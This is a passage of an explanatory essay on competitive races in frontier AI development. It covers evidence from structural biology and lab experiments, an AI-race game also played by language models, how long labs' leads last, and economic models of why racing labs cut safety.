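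In one comparison, structures that were in a recorded race were hardly any worse than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hill and Stein argue that the archive shows only the races that two teams nearly finished, while a scientist's decision to rush depends on the rivals she fears. That seems reasonable, since biologists in their survey put the chance of a rival at 57 percent for a less important project and 72 percent for an important one, but only about 8 percent of ordinary labs' structures were in a recorded race. But it means the evidence on quality depends on indirect measures of competition.

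The survey found a much smaller effect. Biologists who imagined a likely rival scored 3.4 percent lower on an index of the checks they would make before submitting a paper. The drop was 5 to 10 percent for the more demanding checks, which were repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. Across the wider group of fields, competition reduced the planned checks in 10 of 11 estimates, nine of them statistically significant.

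#### Can someone fix rushed work later?

Poor quality matters more when it is hard for others to improve on the work, as it usually is in structural biology. Hill and Stein give the example of a researcher who could spend a year growing crystals and get a structure with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms, or spend six months and get a less sharp one at 3.0. If the researcher takes six months, a second researcher who wants the sharper structure has to grow new crystals and spend the full year. Together they spend 18 months on a result the first could have reached in 12. Drug designers generally need 2.5 ångströms or better, and about 35 percent of the ordinary labs' structures fell short of that.

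Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The range is wide because they had to guess which repeat structures were attempts to fix rushed ones and how much each one cost.

Hill and Stein mention a similar problem in the race for a COVID-19 vaccine. AstraZeneca accidentally gave half doses to some people in its clinical trial, a mistake they think probably came from extreme time pressure. To correct the trial, the company would have had to enrol new volunteers and start almost from scratch. A single case can't show how often this happens, and other vaccine developers under the same pressure may have avoided such mistakes.

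Hill and Stein say their results should hold in fields where researchers agree on which projects matter, where they lose a lot by coming second, and where quality comes from steady effort. AI labs pursue similar capabilities, and testing a system takes steady effort. But if safety depends on a research breakthrough, a few extra months may do little to improve it.

An AI lab has customers who may leave after a bad release, and it can see its rivals' products, while structural biologists mostly race against teams they can't see. The biology is good evidence that people who fear a rival check their work less, but we can't use it to estimate how much less an AI lab would check. The harm from AI could also last longer, because a later team can replace a poor protein structure but may not be able to undo the damage from an unsafe AI system.

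### Games about trust and shared disaster

In laboratory experiments, researchers set the rewards and observe what people do. Such experiments have found that people spend more in contests than the equilibrium amount. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tests racing directly, cites others in which people took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the reward. Tiokhin and Derex (2019), cited by Hill and Stein, found that competing players in a research game gathered less evidence before answering.

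Other experiments have studied assurance games. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked groups of 14 to 16 people to choose a level of effort from 1 to 7. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every point of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every point of their own effort. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

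Everyone choosing 7 is an equilibrium, and the best one for every player. But the lowest effort fell to 1 in every large group within a few rounds, whereas most pairs who played together repeatedly settled on 7. In a large group, one nervous player is enough to make high effort a waste, and each player knows this.

The game resembles frontier AI if one careless lab is enough to cause a disaster. A handful of labs is closer in size to a pair than to a group of 16, which is some reason for hope. But players who did less than the others in this experiment only saved effort, whereas a careless lab may also win customers from a careful one.

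Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, studied groups of ten players who could prevent a large loss to every member by contributing enough in total. Some groups knew the threshold was 150 units, and others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Players could announce targets and pledges before contributing. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, while groups that didn't know it contributed too little.

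Uncertainty about the threshold turns an assurance game into something like a prisoner's dilemma. When the threshold is known, a player whose contribution completes the total saves everyone from the loss, so it makes sense to contribute if the others will. When the threshold is equally likely to be any of 100 values, one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point, and the player who contributes it gets only a tenth of the benefit. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation recovered when they narrowed the range of possible thresholds enough.

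AI labs don't know the level of capability at which a system would become dangerous. This experiment suggests that if that uncertainty is wide, their pledges may fail even when every lab wants to avoid disaster. However, the players were students playing for small sums, not company executives. A lab can also learn about the danger as it goes, while the players could not learn where the threshold was until it was too late.

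### The AI-race experiment

The July 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* combined a race with a choice about safety. The experimenters recruited 471 people online and paired them, and each person played a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 more that round. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it.

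Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned, but only if they won or tied. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 percent risk.

The experimenters had preregistered a prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the two groups behaved almost identically. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices. The experimenters then added the group with a 10 percent maximum, and its rate of Unsafe choices differed from each of the other groups' rates by about a third of a standard deviation. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this difference.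 People chose Unsafe more often at the higher risks according to one caption, but the regressions and the discussion point to less often.

The rules help to explain why people tolerated so much risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 percent. Two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and earns 110.4, but has a 10 percent chance of losing all of it. The expected payoff rises from 59 to about 99. The other player can restore the tie by also choosing Unsafe once, so in a race this close it is very tempting to take a single risk or to match one.

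Players responded strongly to each other. In one of the main regressions, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This is expected in an assurance game, but a player trying to keep a tie would do the same, so the result doesn't show that people would have preferred a safer race.

The evidence for the effect of falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were a full step further behind had about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That estimate was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. The experimenters had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and they warn against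 reading them as proof of cause and effect.

One suggested explanation is that players who fell behind chose Unsafe because they were afraid of losing. They may instead have chosen it because they expected to lose. A loser keeps the money earned in each round and faces no risk of a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 from Unsafe without risk. The experiment doesn't show which motive drove them.

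#### Who bears the risk

In this game, the risk of disaster falls only on the player who takes it. If a winner suffers a setback, the opponent loses nothing, and there is nobody else to harm. The experiment therefore tests how competitive pressure affects people who bear their own risks. It does not test the hazard externality, but a version in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings could.

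People might be even more reckless if others shared the cost. But some people are more careful with other people's money than with their own, and each player would also have reason to fear the other's choices.

The result most likely to apply to AI labs is that competitors respond to each other's risk-taking. The rates of Unsafe choices mean little outside the game, because two strangers who play for a few minutes have no staff, customers or regulators to answer to, and the rules of this race gave the whole prize to a player who was half a step ahead.

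### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had large language models play the same game. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with 340 from the human experiment. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds varied greatly.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
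| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **Humans** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini models** | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average almost exactly, but its patterns of play were different. Pham and colleagues compared the records with 11 common patterns. All 11 appeared among the humans, but more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of them. Nearly all the records from the two Claude models fitted two patterns, both beginning with each player choosing Safe.

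The best predictor of a player's moves also differed between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for humans, it was the opponent's last move. For GPT-5-nano, it was how far ahead or behind the model was. For two of the Gemini models, it was the maximum risk, even though raising that risk from 60 to 90 percent had made little difference to the humans.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, which is closer to the number of frontier labs. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, in line with the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Without that description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe more than 80 percent of the time in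 either position. Adding players had no consistent effect across models.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time, and an expected payoff only 17 percent. When they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the model's choices depended on which letter stood for which option. This model wasn't one of the seven compared with humans, so those seven may have understood the game better.

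We can't infer from these results what the people who run AI labs would do. The results matter more if companies start to let AI agents make competitive decisions, because two agents with the same rules and rewards may take very different risks.

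## Does the first lab to arrive win a lasting prize?

In the contest model, two equal firms each spend a quarter of the prize, so a prize ten times as large draws ten times the spending. The patent race is a good model of frontier AI only if the first lab to reach a capability wins something large and keeps it. The prize could be a commercial lead, which brings customers and profit; a research lead that sustains itself because the lab uses its AI to build better AI; or lasting dominance over every rival, for the lab or its government.

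How long the prize lasts matters as much as its yearly value. A patent usually lasts 20 years. At an interest rate of 10 percent, 20 years of steady profit are worth 86 percent as much as the same profit earned forever, while four months of profit are worth only 3 percent as much.

### How long do commercial leads last?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into a single index of how capable AI models are. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI had the best score at the start of 2025, and the lead has changed hands at least seven times since.

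| New leader | Lab | Took the lead | Lab kept it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 16 days |
| **o3** | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 7 months |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 23 days |
| **GPT-5.2 Pro** | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 6 months |
| **Claude Fable 5** | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | About 3 months |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | OpenAI | September 2026 | About 2 months |
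| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | November 2026 | |

The September entry comes from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and the November one from Globaia, which charts the same index.

Counting changes of leader makes the contest look more even than it was, because OpenAI was out of first place for only 39 days between January 2025 and June 2026. The margins can also be too small to mean much. Claude Fable 5 took the lead by 0.8 points, when each score was uncertain by about 3 points either way. GPT-6 Astra led overall in September but scored three points below Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, so a customer buying AI for programming might have ranked Claude Fable 5.1 higher.

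Open-weight models limit what a leader can charge, because anyone can download them and sell access. They were about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

The lag may be longer for some valuable skills. Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October. The newsletter Interconnects argues that a popular index of general ability overstates the ability of open models, and that closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible while open models catch up on older tasks.

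A given level of ability also gets cheaper very quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work that found falls of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another.

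If the cost falls 13-fold a year, it drops by more than half in four months. The leader's profit may not fall as fast, because its own costs are falling too. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier models also become cheaper to run at any given level of capability. But a lab that stops improving its models will soon have little to sell that others can't. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

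The money labs can raise from customers and investors has also shifted, and their spending on computing power is a rough guide to it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Despite OpenAI's early lead, Anthropic's computing bill is growing faster, at fourfold a year compared with OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

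The commercial prize therefore looks more like a championship that labs contest every few months than a patent. A lab near the front can still earn a great deal, and labs still have reason to hurry because a short delay can use up most of a short lead.

### What could take the place of a patent?

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from using an invention, even people who came up with it independently. A lab can patent a particular method, but it can't patent the ability to write software or prove theorems. If a rival trains a model with the same ability in another way, the first lab has no claim against it, so a lab can keep rivals out only by having something they lack.

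Computing power is the strongest candidate for a lasting advantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay argues that labs with a tenth of the computing power probably can't make up the difference with better methods, partly because finding those methods takes a lot of computing. Most of a lab's computing goes on experiments rather than on training the final model. But a shortage of chips mainly separates rich labs from poor ones, so it limits the number of serious contestants without deciding whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic wins.

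Secrecy protects a lead for less time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several labs released their own within months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which one lab gets ahead with a new idea, then others work out what it did and catch up.

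Rivals can also learn from the product itself through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's essay estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) from Anthropic's Claude. About 4 billion were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of another model, DeepSeek-R1. The essay guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for part, but not all, of a tenfold shortage of computing power. A lab could prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the income from selling it.

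Data and existing customers have protected labs less than one might expect. Google has huge amounts of data, plenty of chips, and products such as Search and Android where it can offer its models. Yet in an informal survey cited in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, fewer than one percent of respondents preferred Gemini for coding. Programmers can switch tools easily, though, so customers in other markets might be more loyal.

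### When does a lead feed on itself?

Even if these barriers are temporary, they can produce a permanent lead if the leader can use its advantage to gain a bigger one. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, works out when this happens. It models two blocs of countries that have AI capable of any human work, but the same feedbacks could operate between labs.

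In the simplest case, chips are plentiful and whatever gave the leader its head start has ended. The leader still has better AI (the quality gap) and uses it more widely (the deployment gap). Imitation closes the quality gap at a rate *q*, and the follower's adoption of AI closes the deployment gap at a rate *d*. But wider use generates data and experience that improve the leader's AI, with strength β, and better AI encourages wider use, with strength ρ.

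Yearly change in quality gap = β × deployment gap − *q* × quality gap

Yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × quality gap − *d* × deployment gap

The lead grows if β × ρ is larger than *q* × *d*. Suppose both gaps start equal and would close at 20 percent a year if left alone. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps shrink by 10 percent a year and halve in about seven years. At 0.3, they grow by 10 percent a year and double in about seven years. Whether the lead grows or shrinks doesn't depend on its original size.

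Better AI can also speed up AI research directly. If this effect outweighs imitation, *q* becomes negative and the lead grows whatever the other values are. At the highest value Sytsma considers, the quality gap would double in under 18 months.

A chip shortage slows the leader, because the leader can't use more AI than its hardware allows. But the leader also has more income to spend on hardware. If μ is how strongly extra income raises hardware investment, and *h* is the rate at which the hardware gap closes, the lead now grows when β × μ is larger than *q* × (*h* − μ). With *q* and *h* at 0.2 and μ at 0.05, β has to exceed 0.6. Doubling μ to 0.1 lowers that threshold to 0.2. Sytsma treats 0.1 as the upper limit, roughly equal to putting an extra 10 percent of national income into AI hardware every year. Slow investment in other kinds of capital can delay the leader's gains, but it doesn't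 make an unstable race stable.

The framework is more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting the outcome. Nobody has measured β or ρ for AI this capable, so Sytsma's simulations draw each uniformly at random from between 0 and 1. That choice favours divergence, since about 65 percent of such draws would make the lead grow when chips are plentiful, even with the fastest catch-up rates in the simulations. Gaps can also grow without limit in the equations, and Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap might settle at a very large but finite size.

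The leading lab has changed often, which suggests that imitation has so far been stronger than feedback. Automated research is the best argument that this will change.

### Would automated research settle the race?

Suppose a lab is four months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make its research four times as fast. If its rivals can't do the same, then over the next year it makes as much progress as it would have made in four years at the old speed, while they make one year's worth. Its lead grows from four months' worth of progress to 40.

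If the rivals reach the same point four months later and speed up just as much, they remain four months behind. But the leader now makes as much progress in four months as it used to make in 16, so the gap in ability is four times as wide. If crossing some threshold of ability gives a lab a decisive advantage, a four-month lead could then be enough to secure it.

Automation could also make ideas harder to copy. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that, unlike human researchers, AIs doing research presumably won't leave to found competitors. A lab with a fast-improving internal system might also decide that research is a better use of its chips than serving customers, which would stop rivals from distilling its models.

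Labs already use AI heavily in research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. This spending measures how much AI they use, not how much faster they make discoveries. In October 2026, Epoch AI said that AI could not yet automate AI research.

One reason to doubt that leads would grow so quickly is that researchers need computing power for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this argument with a standard economic formula in which neither input can fully replace the other. If both count equally, and *L* is the amount of research labour compared with today, the speed of progress compared with today is

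(½ + ½ × *L*^−0.2)^−5

With ten times as many researchers, a lab progresses about 2.8 times as fast, and with a million times as many, about 24 times as fast. Without more chips, even an unlimited number of researchers can't raise the speed-up beyond 32 times. That limit is too high to be very reassuring, since a fourfold speed-up transformed the race in the example above.

Trammell objects that a lab can't divide research among unlimited workers. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's work. Progress keeps accelerating at full strength only if methods for dividing up research improve at least as fast as research effort grows. If they improve more slowly, progress accelerates less, and if they improve slowly enough, it becomes faster but doesn't keep accelerating. These limits should hurt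 the leader most, because it has the most AI researchers to coordinate, and that would give followers more time to copy its results.

We don't know which side is right. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, concludes that there isn't enough evidence to forecast how far automated research will go, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

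### Could a lead become lasting dominance?

Even a large research lead might not let a country dominate others. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI won't free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a rival, a state would have to destroy or block practically all of the rival's nuclear weapons on the first attempt, with no realistic way to test the plan. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks.

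This is a strong argument against military conquest of a nuclear power. It applies less to countries without nuclear weapons, and it doesn't rule out the economic dominance that Sytsma describes. A lab's own government might also take control of such a powerful system, and then the lab would not collect the prize.

### The prize that labs believe in

Labs and investors have to decide how much to spend before they know what the prize is worth. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. He is writing about states that might attack a rival's AI programme, but company budgets depend on such beliefs too.

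Suppose the prize is worth 20, but two labs think it is worth 100. Each spends 25, so together they spend 50 on a prize worth 20. If both knew the true value, each would spend 5. If only one lab overestimates the prize, it spends about 14 and the other spends about 3. Total spending is then about 17 instead of 10, even though the lab that knows the true value spends less.

A lab needn't be confident of a huge prize to behave this way. If a commercial lead is certain and worth 10, and a permanent lead worth 1,000 has a 5 percent chance, the expected prize is 60, and 50 of that comes from an outcome the lab considers unlikely. Past changes of leader do little to correct this belief, because someone who holds it can reply that research was not yet automated. Structural biologists overestimated the harm of being scooped by a factor of almost three even though they had seen many races finish,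 and labs have never seen a race for a permanent lead finish.

### What would show that the prize is growing?

The clearest sign of a lasting prize would be one lab staying ahead for longer, by a margin too wide to be measurement error. The top score rose from 166 in September to 174 in November 2026, which would be about seven months of progress at the earlier pace. But in early November Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, so the two scores may not be comparable. The lead would be more convincing if rivals still hadn't matched it several months later.

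If progress speeds up, followers can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows, so their lag in months doesn't fully measure how far behind they are. That lag has also shown no clear trend so far. Epoch AI's second estimate of the general lag of open-weight models was slightly higher than its first, while AISI found that their lag in cyber skills had shrunk.

It would also be revealing if labs began to hold back their best systems for their own research despite strong customer demand. A lab might do this for safety reasons, so it would matter whether it then pulled further ahead. Sytsma recommends tracking how quickly AI use grows, how much goes into hardware, and how much models improve from being used.

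Trammell suggests testing the research feedback directly by giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. Researchers could measure the team size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. If it increases quickly, a lab with more chips and better agents has a better chance of turning a short lead into a long one.

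## Why would labs racing for a prize cut safety?

A large prize for finishing first gives labs a reason to spend heavily on speed. In the classic patent-race models, a firm that hurries endangers nobody, so theorists studying safety also let each lab choose how cautious to be, with more caution lowering its chance of winning. Their models differ mainly in who is harmed if something goes wrong and in what the labs know about each other. These differences lead some models to opposite conclusions about whether more labs, or more openness between labs, would make the race safer.

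### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each lab has a capability *c* that it can't change and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each lab's score is *c* − *s*, and the lab with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works safely is the winner's *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

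The winner gets a payoff of 1 if its AI is safe, and every lab gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, a lab gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between labs. At *e* = 0 the labs don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each lab's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability usually decides the race, so a lab gains little by cutting safety.

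Suppose two labs, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A lab could be in this position if it knows its staff and budget but not how hard the problem is. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. A lab that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, which adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. It also adds a 1 percent risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The two effects cancel, so both labs stay completely safe.

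If each lab knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium a lab with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/2. The stronger lab still wins, but if both labs are weak, the winner has taken a large risk. The chance of disaster averages 33 percent.

If each lab knows both labs' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is ahead by 0.3, for example, chooses a safety level of 0.3. The follower could then match the leader's score only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. If the leader were any safer, the follower could win while still taking some precautions. The chance of disaster averages 42 percent.

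The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What each lab knows | Two labs, enmity 1 | Two labs, enmity 0.5 | Five labs, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| **Its own capability** | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity between labs never makes the race safer, and adding labs usually makes it more dangerous. With four rivals, a lab that knows no lab's capability, including its own, expects a one-in-five chance of winning, so its own carelessness will probably never matter. Yet cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer rivals.

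Adding labs can reduce the chance of disaster if each lab knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ (the importance of capability) at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two labs to five lowers that chance from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. This is because only weak labs take risks in that case, and a weak lab is unlikely to be the most capable of five.

### What rivals know about each other

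Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that labs are safest, on average, when they know least. Knowing more can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far apart the labs are in capability. In the two-lab example, the gap is more than 1 in a quarter of races, and the leader then takes full precautions. When the gap is only 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines this balance for two states racing to build a military technology that could harm both. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), shows that the balance depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead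 in performance raises the chance of winning.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the tiniest lead guarantees victory. If luck also matters, cutting safety does less to improve a competitor's chances. Competitors that know they are far apart then become much more careful, and only close rivals keep taking large risks. A competitor that knows only its own capability can't rule out a close rival, so it remains willing to take those risks. When a lead is only moderately decisive, the race is therefore often safer if competitors know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

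The top AI labs have usually been only months apart, and information does the least to reduce the pressure to cut safety when competitors are that close. But a race in which the lead changes every few months doesn't look very decisive, unless the labs expect automated research to make it decisive.

The 2022 version also lets the loser's carelessness contribute to a disaster. The more it contributes, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because losers tend to be weaker competitors that take fewer precautions. Each competitor can also rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own. Emery and colleagues compare this to cutting carbon emissions, where one country can leave the work to others, and contrast it with building a dyke.

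Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, look more closely at the trailing competitor. In their model, two states know each other's progress, and each gains knowledge by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a powerful version of the technology that it understands poorly, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states.

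If enmity between the two states is moderate, or the laggard is very far behind, the laggard holds back from cutting corners on safety unless it catches up. The race is then safer while one state has a clear lead. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners to get ahead, and the danger falls if it catches up by learning. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the finish. Runners who are level may not risk being caught cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner just out of contention is tempted to take a shortcut.

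In most patent-race models, a firm that falls behind spends less, which makes the race less intense. But a lagging firm that can save time by skipping safety work may be the most dangerous competitor, even if it has little money.

Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose the powerful version of a system has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster and the weaker version has a 10 percent chance, so a state deploys the weaker one. If research cuts the powerful version's risk to 20 percent, the state may switch to it and double the danger. If research cuts that risk to 5 percent, switching makes everyone safer. Such research is more likely to help when rivals are bitter enemies, because they would have deployed the powerful version anyway.

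### Short races and long ones

A race can produce too little safety even if only the risk-taker suffers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds in which players can see whether their opponents were safe in the previous round. Safe players give up some of their earnings to take precautions. Unsafe players move faster, but may suffer a setback that destroys everything they have earned. Players tend to copy whoever is doing better.

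Suppose unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, so that almost all the reward comes from winning. Two unsafe players split the prize, as two safe players do, but they get it in two-thirds of the time. If they avoid a setback, they therefore earn 1.5 times as much per round. Both would do better by being safe if the chance of a setback is above 33 percent.

But safe behaviour doesn't spread at that point. Suppose a player's opponent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe player gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one, an average of a quarter. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, an average of three quarters, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. Without setbacks, the unsafe player therefore gets 4.5 times as much per unit of time. Being safe is the better choice only if an unsafe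 player's chance of escaping a setback is below 1 in 4.5, which means a risk above about 78 percent.

Between 33 and 78 percent, players end up unsafe although all would be better off safe. The prize alone causes this, without any hazard externality. For frontier AI, the prize and a hazard externality could both operate at once, and Gan tries to measure how much each contributes.

Han and colleagues conclude that below 33 percent, unsafe development is better for welfare and regulation could do harm. They say their results also hold if a setback hurts the other racers. However, they measure welfare by the racers' average earnings. If most of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the labs, a risk that the racers would accept could still be far too high for everyone else.

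In a long race, income from each round matters more than the final prize. In one example, the prize is 10,000 and each round brings in 4. The prize is worth 100 a round if the race takes 100 rounds, so winning matters most, but only 0.01 a round if it takes a million. With a 60 percent risk of a setback, unsafe players dominate the short race, while safe players and those who copy their opponent's last move dominate the long one.

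The same lab could therefore behave differently depending on when it expects the race to end. A lab that expects to sell successive models for decades has a lot of future income to protect. One that expects automated research to produce a permanent winner within two years has the incentives of a short race, even if its forecast turns out to be wrong.

### A fixed budget and more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm no matter which one causes it.

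A simplified example with invented numbers shows how their results can arise. The winner gets a prize worth 1, and every firm loses 1 if doom occurs. Each firm spends a share *x* of its budget on speed and the rest on safety, and its AGI causes doom with probability *x*. The firms' budgets total 1, so their combined hazard rate would be 1 a year if they spent everything on speed. The interest rate is 10 percent.

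Winning is worth 1 − 2*x* to a firm, because it gets the prize with probability 1 − *x* and suffers doom with probability *x*. Spending a larger share on speed also makes the firm's AGI more dangerous if it wins, which takes away another 2*x*. As in the patent race, an arrival also costs the firm its place in the race, worth *V*. Each of *n* equal firms therefore raises its spending on speed until

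1 − 4*x* = *V*

where

*V* = *x* / (0.1 + *x*) × [(1 − *x*)/*n* − *x*]

The term in square brackets is the value of AGI's arrival to an average firm, which has a one-in-*n* chance of winning the prize if AGI is safe but bears the full risk of doom. The fraction in front adjusts that value for the time until AGI arrives.

| Number of firms | Chance of doom | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Chance of doom if every budget is ten times as large |
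|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 14% | 0.71 | 6% |
| **2** | 22% | 0.17 | 20% |
| **3** | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| **5** | 27% | −0.13 | 28% |

Dividing the same total budget among more firms moves money from safety to speed. AGI arrives after an average of 6.9 years with one firm and 3.7 years with five, and it is more dangerous with five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting up an industry has the same effects.

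They also find that above a critical number of firms, three in the example, firms race to build AGI even though they expect it to make them worse off. With five firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that quit while its rivals carried on would still suffer if one of them caused doom, and it would lose its own chance of the prize. Its expected loss would rise from 0.09 to 0.19.

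The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, suggests that this helps explain why some leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing heavily in the technology. But a leader who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or that rivals would be less careful, could behave the same way.

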